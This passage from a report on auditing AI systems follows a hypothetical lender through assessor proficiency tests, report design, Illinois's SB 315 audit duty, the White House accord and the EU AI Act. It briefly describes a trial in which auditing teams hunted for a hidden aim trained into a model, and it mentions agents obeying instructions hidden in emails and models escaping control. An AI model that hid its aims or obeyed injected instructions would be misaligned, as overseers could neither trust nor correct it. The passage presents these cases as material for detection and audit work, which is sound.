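The body would also have a great deal of power over auditors, since a firm that annoyed it could lose both its accreditation and its assignments. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and wants the agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and a government that wanted to make an AI company look good or bad could start by influencing who audited it. Assigning audits at random among qualified firms would help, if someone outside the clearinghouse could check that the draw was random.

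### Testing an assessor's skill

Most of these schemes check what an assessor has written down, such as its procedures, its staff's qualifications and its policy on conflicts of interest. These matter, but an assessor can meet every such requirement and still miss faults in a system. Testing its skill requires giving it a problem whose answer someone else already knows.

Laboratories routinely do this and call it *proficiency testing*. Suppose an organiser sends 30 laboratories identical bottles of water, each containing 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and expects competent laboratories' results to have a standard deviation of 0.5. By convention, a result within two standard deviations of the true value is satisfactory, and one more than three away is a failure. A laboratory that reports 10.6 is therefore satisfactory, at 1.2 standard deviations, while one that reports 11.8 fails, at 3.6.

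A test of AI assurance firms could use copies of an invented lender's systems with planted faults. One copy might have an outdated leaflet in the AI assistant's document store, a model that reads some incomes as zero, training records with the early repayments missing, and a manager's approval dated a week after the change it approved. Another copy would have no planted faults, to identify firms that report many problems in every system and so find most of the real ones by chance. Every firm would get the same time and access, and the organiser would count the faults each firm found and its false alarms.

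The test would need many faults. If a firm finds 7 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 40% to 89%. Ten faults are therefore enough to identify a very poor firm, but not to rank two ordinary ones. If a firm finds 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. The organiser would have to keep inventing new faults, since firms would remember the old ones, and would need to stop firms from assigning more skilled staff to the test than to their clients. Faults in governance are harder to plant, but the organiser could supply interview transcripts in which the head of lending and a loan officer contradict each other.

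Researchers at Anthropic ran a trial along these lines in 2025. They secretly trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The trial is weak evidence about how firms compare, because the teams were researchers rather than commercial assurance firms and they tested only one model with one main fault. It shows that such a test is practical, and that a firm's score would depend heavily on the access it had.

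When planting faults is too expensive, two firms can examine the same real system separately. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The first firm found 6 of the second firm's 10, which suggests that it catches about 60% of all faults. Since it found 12, the total is probably about 20 (12/0.6). Between them the firms found 16, so both missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the faults one firm finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. If both firms find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

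### What should a buyer ask a provider?

A lender choosing an assessor can't wait for any of these schemes, but it can ask some of the same questions itself.

- What exactly does your accreditation cover? The provider should be able to produce its schedule of accreditation, which sets out the scope. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI runs to 34 pages and lists offices from Reston to Ho Chi Minh City. A firm with accreditation to certify information-security management doesn't automatically have it for AI, and accreditation to certify management systems doesn't cover testing a model.
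- Who will do the work, and for how many days? The lender should ask for names, and for similar systems those people have tested. A famous firm may send people who have never seen a credit model.
- Can we see a report that disappointed the client? The provider can remove the client's name. If every assessment it has ever done ended well, it has been either very lucky or very accommodating.
- What have you missed? An experienced assessor should be able to describe a fault that came to light after the report, and what the firm now does differently.
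- Who else can check your work? The provider should keep the test questions, answers and marks, and the contract should let a second assessor see them.
- What else do you sell us, or hope to? The answer bears on the conflicts of interest that come with repeat business and consulting.

The lender can also test the assessor's skill by planting three faults in the test copy of its system before the assessment starts and telling only its board and the investor. It should check that none of the faults can reach a real applicant, and remove them afterwards. An assessor who normally catches half of such faults would miss all three one time in eight, so a single bad result doesn't prove incompetence. But the assessor should have to explain that result before anyone relies on the rest of the report.

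## What should an assurance report say, and who can require one?

The investor buying the lender's loans will probably never meet the assessor or watch a test, so the written report has to show what the assessor examined, how sure the assessor is, and when readers should stop relying on the result. An assessor has this information by the end of the work but may be tempted to leave some of it out because it makes the conclusion look narrower.

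### The parts of a usable report

The first page should identify the system precisely enough for a reader to check that the lender still uses it, for example as "version 3 of the loan-default model, with a cut-off of 12%" or "configuration 14 of the assistant". The report also needs to give the dates of the testing and the period the evidence covers. A report from March 2026 might depend on loans made in 2024, which matters a lot if unemployment has risen since.

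The *criteria* come next, with the date the parties agreed on them and the name of whoever proposed them. Readers should know, for example, if the lender suggested a limit of 2% wrong answers after a private trial had given 1.4%.

The report then lists the *evidence*, including how the assessor chose it. Forty change records drawn at random from 212 by the assessor are better evidence than forty picked by the lender. The report should list each refused request for evidence separately, with who refused, why, and which conclusion the refusal weakens. It should also distinguish records the lender wouldn't share from records that don't exist, because hiding a log of loan officers' overrides is a different problem from never having kept one.

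The report should describe each test in enough detail for another assessor to repeat it. The description should cover where the questions came from, who marked the answers, how many times the assessor ran each question, and whether the system could have recognised the test. The report should give counts and a range of uncertainty as well as a percentage, because "98.6% accurate" could describe 70 answers or 3,000.

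A *finding* is most useful when it separates the fact, the cause and the consequence, because a company that disputes the cause may still have to accept the fact. For a lender's model, the fact might be that it predicted 20 defaults among a group of self-employed borrowers and 52 defaulted. The likely cause is that the training records contained very few such people. The consequence is that the lender approved loans it meant to reject, and some of those borrowers now have debts they can't repay.

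Assessors should put *exclusions* beside the conclusion, where a hurried reader will see them, not in an appendix. The *level of confidence* should include whether the assurance is limited or reasonable and what the assessor took on trust. Assessors should also state what would make each conclusion lapse, such as a new configuration or an end date.

### Remedies and deadlines

A list of recommendations with no dates is easy to ignore. The report can give each remedy an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence that would close the finding:

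| Finding | Remedy | Owner | Deadline | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model underestimates risk for self-employed applicants | Loan officers decide these applications without the model | Head of lending | 3 April | A later sample of applications shows no automatic decisions |
| A manager approved a model change a week after it went live | The software blocks any release without approval | Head of data | 30 April | The assessor tries to release an unapproved change in the test copy, and fails |
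| The vendor can update the language model without notice | A dated version, or advance notice of updates | Head of purchasing | 30 June | The signed contract |

The assessor should specify the required result and let the lender design how to achieve it, so that the assessor doesn't end up judging their own work next year. The report should also say what happens if the lender misses a deadline. The simplest rule is that the assessor tells everyone who received the report about the missed deadline.

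### A conclusion for the lender

Accountants have names for conclusions that fall short of a clean one. A *qualified* conclusion is favourable except for a stated problem. An *adverse* conclusion means the problems are so widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong. In a *disclaimer*, the practitioner gives no conclusion because there was not enough evidence.

One report can contain more than one kind. The lender's might read:

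> In our opinion, defaults on loans made in 2024 were within the ranges agreed on 12 January 2026 for version 3 of the default model, except among self-employed borrowers. For 200 self-employed borrowers with estimates of 8% to 12%, the model predicted 20 defaults and there were 52. Readers should not rely on its estimates for self-employed applicants. Among the 1,400 applicants who stated their group, the approval rate for group B was 0.75 times the rate for group A. The agreed minimum was 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.67 to 0.85, is too wide to show whether the model meets that minimum. In our opinion, configuration 14 of the assistant gives wrong answers to at most 2% of questions in English about personal loans. We found 42 errors in 3,000 answers, or 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 1.9%. We give no conclusion on whether the vendor of the language model keeps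 applicants' messages, because the vendor refused to show us its deletion logs. Our conclusion on the assistant lapses on 30 June 2026, or earlier if its configuration or language model changes. Our conclusion on the default model lapses when the lender retrains it or changes the cut-off.

This wording is harder to quote than "independently assessed", partly by design. The lender's marketing department could still quote the third paragraph alone, so the contract should forbid the lender to quote a conclusion without its exceptions.

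The paragraph on group B will probably cause the most argument. The sample is too small to support the lender, who will want to say that the assessor found no breach, or a critic, who will want to say that the model failed. A bigger sample would settle the question, and the lender could reasonably be given a deadline for collecting one.

### Who should see the full report?

The lender's board and its internal validator need the full report because they have to fix the problems it identifies. An investor about to buy the loans should get nearly all of it, under a promise of confidentiality. The assessor can remove customers' details and the exact wording of any attack that still works from that copy. A supervisor with the legal power to request the report should get all of it.

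The vendor should see the findings about its language model so that it can respond, but it should not see the unused test questions. Applicants need a page in plain language explaining that a model is used in deciding their applications, that it has a known weakness in handling applications from self-employed people, and how to ask for a person to look at their case.

Most people will read only the summary, so whoever writes it has considerable power. The assessor should write it, or at least have the right to reject it. A good check is to give the summary to someone who hasn't seen the report and ask them who the model works badly for. If they can't answer, the summary has left out the main finding.

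### Correcting facts without changing conclusions

The lender should see a draft of the report, because assessors make mistakes. Suppose the draft criticises a manager for approving a change late. The lender produces an email showing that the manager approved it two days before release and filled in the form afterwards. The assessor should correct the error and reduce the finding to one about record-keeping.

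Suppose the lender asks the assessor to replace "52 defaults against 20 predicted" with "somewhat elevated losses", or to delete the finding because officers have started to decide those cases by hand. Neither request corrects an error, so the assessor should keep the finding as written. The assessor can add that the lender says officers now decide those cases by hand, and whether anyone has tested that change.

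A few rules make this easier to enforce. The lender has ten working days to comment in writing, and each comment must identify a particular statement and supply evidence. The assessor logs every resulting change, with the old wording, and keeps the log where a second assessor can inspect it. If the lender still disagrees with the assessor, it can add a signed reply at the end of the report, so readers can see whether it disputes the numbers or only the tone.

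### What Illinois requires from 2028

The assessed company usually decides whether to have an assessment. The clearest exception in the United States is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

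The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The lender is far from qualifying, but its vendor may well qualify.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Misquoting interest rates to everyone in Illinois would not count.

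A company could pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it, since it defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so the audit covers those statements too. A serious auditor will have to check whether the company's published claims about its models are true, as well as whether staff completed the required paperwork. Nobody will know how far auditors go in checking those claims until the first reports appear.

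The rules on auditors are fairly strict. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

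The report must describe the method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, any material departure from the requirements and any conflicts of interest. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, list the people who did the work and carry the lead auditor's signature. The Act doesn't require a list of exclusions, a level of confidence or conditions under which the conclusion lapses, but a good auditor can add them.

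Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Under the Act, the company also sends the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general, and it may still redact the report itself if they ask to see it. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) overstates this access when it says they receive "the audit report".

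Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. It is also roughly the starting price of an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four AI Assurance Levels, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

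Companies may worry about publicity and lawsuits. The law firm Cooley warns that audit findings can become evidence in investigations and litigation, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. Privilege has legitimate uses, but a company could limit what the auditor sees by sending every awkward document through its lawyers.

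### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
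2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

This is close to how a bank divides the work between model owners, validators, auditors and the board. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also doubted how much outsiders could do with such complex models.

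Mascellino describes the auditor's job as checking the controls, whereas The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The second is a much bigger job, because a company's monitoring could work exactly as planned and still miss model misbehavior that it wasn't designed to detect.

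The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

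An auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for agreed internal standards to audit against. This delay could be useful if the auditor can comment on the standards without helping to write them. A company could also meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then publish nothing for years.

Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules, but they are right about the incentive, because a developer that only wants to keep its promise has no reason to pay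 for 60 days' work if 10 days' also counts.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but Duball reported on 30 September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

### The EU AI Act and other laws

The European Union regulates AI mainly according to how it is used, so its rules cover much smaller companies than Illinois's do. Providers of certain high-risk systems must pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks a system against the requirements of the EU AI Act. They must also keep technical documentation, manage risks and monitor the system after it goes on the market.

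Under the Act as first adopted, providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including judging whether individuals are creditworthy. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside *notified body*, especially if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's own procedure, which often includes an outside check.

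If the lender did business in the EU, its default model would therefore be high-risk, but the lender could assess the model itself. An investor who hears that the model "conforms to the EU AI Act" should therefore ask who did the assessment. The lender would also have to do the monitoring, because it is both the model's provider and its deployer. The assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk as long as it only explained loans.

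Other laws go further in particular areas. Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, and that Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI before deployment and again after significant changes. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software. California's new laws regulate assessors but don't require anyone to hire one.

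### Contracts

None of the American measures above requires the lender to commission an outside assessment of its default model, but the investor can require one by refusing to buy the loans without it. A contract can also be more exact than a statute. It can specify the model version, the pass marks and who will see the report, and it can let the investor return loans made after a finding expired.

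The lender can make demands of its own suppliers in the same way. It needs advance notice of updates to the language model and evidence of what happens to applicants' messages. A large AI company is unlikely to let a small lender's assessor into its offices or negotiate special terms. The realistic alternative is a standard report that the company commissions once and shows to all its customers.

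Technology companies already do this with *SOC 2*, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The joint certification from AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. Desai considers it promising because it adds technical testing, with new tests every quarter, to established assurance practice.

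The SOC 2 examination could show that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions, and the technical tests could show whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in an email. Neither would reveal that the default model underestimates the risk that self-employed borrowers will default.

Quarterly tests can still miss many configurations. If the lender installs ten a year, four rounds of tests leave at least six untested, unless a change also triggers a test.

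### Insurance

An insurer can make an assessment a condition of cover, as it might with a fire alarm. Suppose the lender has a 4% chance each year of a $1.5 million claim over its AI systems. The expected cost to the insurer is $60,000 a year. If an assessment and the repairs that follow would halve that chance, the insurer would save $30,000 a year and could cut the premium by up to that amount. That is only half the price of a $60,000 assessment, so the lender would need another reason to buy one, such as the insurer refusing cover without it.

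Insurance policies can also reinforce the rule that findings expire. If the insurer pays only for claims about a tested configuration, the lender has a strong reason to log its changes and retest. But that clause could leave an applicant with a valid claim against an uninsured lender that can't pay.

An organisation that both certifies and insures a system loses money when the certificate is wrong, unlike most assessors. That should make it strict about faults that lead to claims. It has less reason to care about an applicant whom the system wrongly rejects and who never finds out, because that applicant won't sue.

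### Do audits lend companies credibility they haven't earned?

Some critics think an audit can do more harm than no audit. A reader who distrusts an unaudited lender may trust one labelled "audited" without asking what the audit covered. Desai accepts that customers can mistake a narrow finding for an endorsement of the whole system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

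A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 of every 100 lending systems have a serious fault. A careful assessor passes 76 of the 80 sound systems and 6 of the 20 faulty ones. Of the 82 systems that pass, 7% are faulty, so a pass is useful evidence. A lenient assessor passes the same 76 sound systems but 18 of the faulty ones. Of those 94 systems, 19% are faulty, almost the same as the 20% among all systems. If readers can't tell the two assessors apart, they will trust both passes equally, and the lenient assessor's clients will benefit from the careful assessor's work.

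The usual reply is that a bad assessor risks its reputation. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's books. The example slightly weakens the argument, because the risk of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving the books.

Audits sometimes lead to repairs, and a well-designed one can do more good than harm even if it creates some false comfort. Some evidence comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published tests of such software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. It was far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They found that all three companies had released new versions within seven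 months of the first audit, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. This comparison makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving at the same speed without the audit. But nobody chose at random which companies to audit first, and the repeat test used the same set of faces, so the three companies in the first audit may have improved more on that test than in real use. People may also not want even a more accurate product used on them.

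The researchers chose the products and published the results with the companies' names. No company paid them or could veto the report. The study is therefore good evidence for public audits, but much weaker evidence for a report that the lender commissions and keeps private.

The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports both sides, because the old audits hid pollution and the reformed ones reduced it. The objection is probably right about audits where the company picks the assessor, sets the scope and controls publication, but it is a poor reason to give up on other kinds of audit.

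### Do audits shut out small firms?

A $60,000 assessment costs a company with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.01% of that revenue. It costs a lender with $5 million in revenue 1.2%, which could be most of its profit for the year. Desai warns that a process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. The Common Criteria scheme in cybersecurity had this problem. Large companies may also welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

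Illinois deals with this by exempting companies below its revenue threshold from the audit. That protects small firms, but revenue is a rough guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's most capable models and earn almost nothing in its first year. It would still have to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to be audited.

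For a lender, the number of people affected and the harm a mistake can do are better guides than the firm's size to whether it needs an assessment. A firm with five employees that rejects 50,000 applicants a year needs one more than a big retailer whose chatbot recommends shoes. The small firm's assessment can still be modest. The assessor could spend most of the time on the default model, ask the assistant 600 questions instead of 3,000, and report the wider range of uncertainty that results.

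Sharing lowers the cost further. If a vendor with 1,000 business customers pays $1 million for an audit, that comes to $1,000 per customer. A trade association could also commission test questions about personal loans for all its members, though it would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly. Each lender would still have to test with its own documents and applicants, which a shared audit can't cover.

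Some firms won't be able to afford even this. If a lender can't pay to find out whether its model works for the applicants it rejects, it can use a simpler model that its own staff can check, or let loan officers decide. Exempting the lender from any check would save it money, but applicants would bear the risk.
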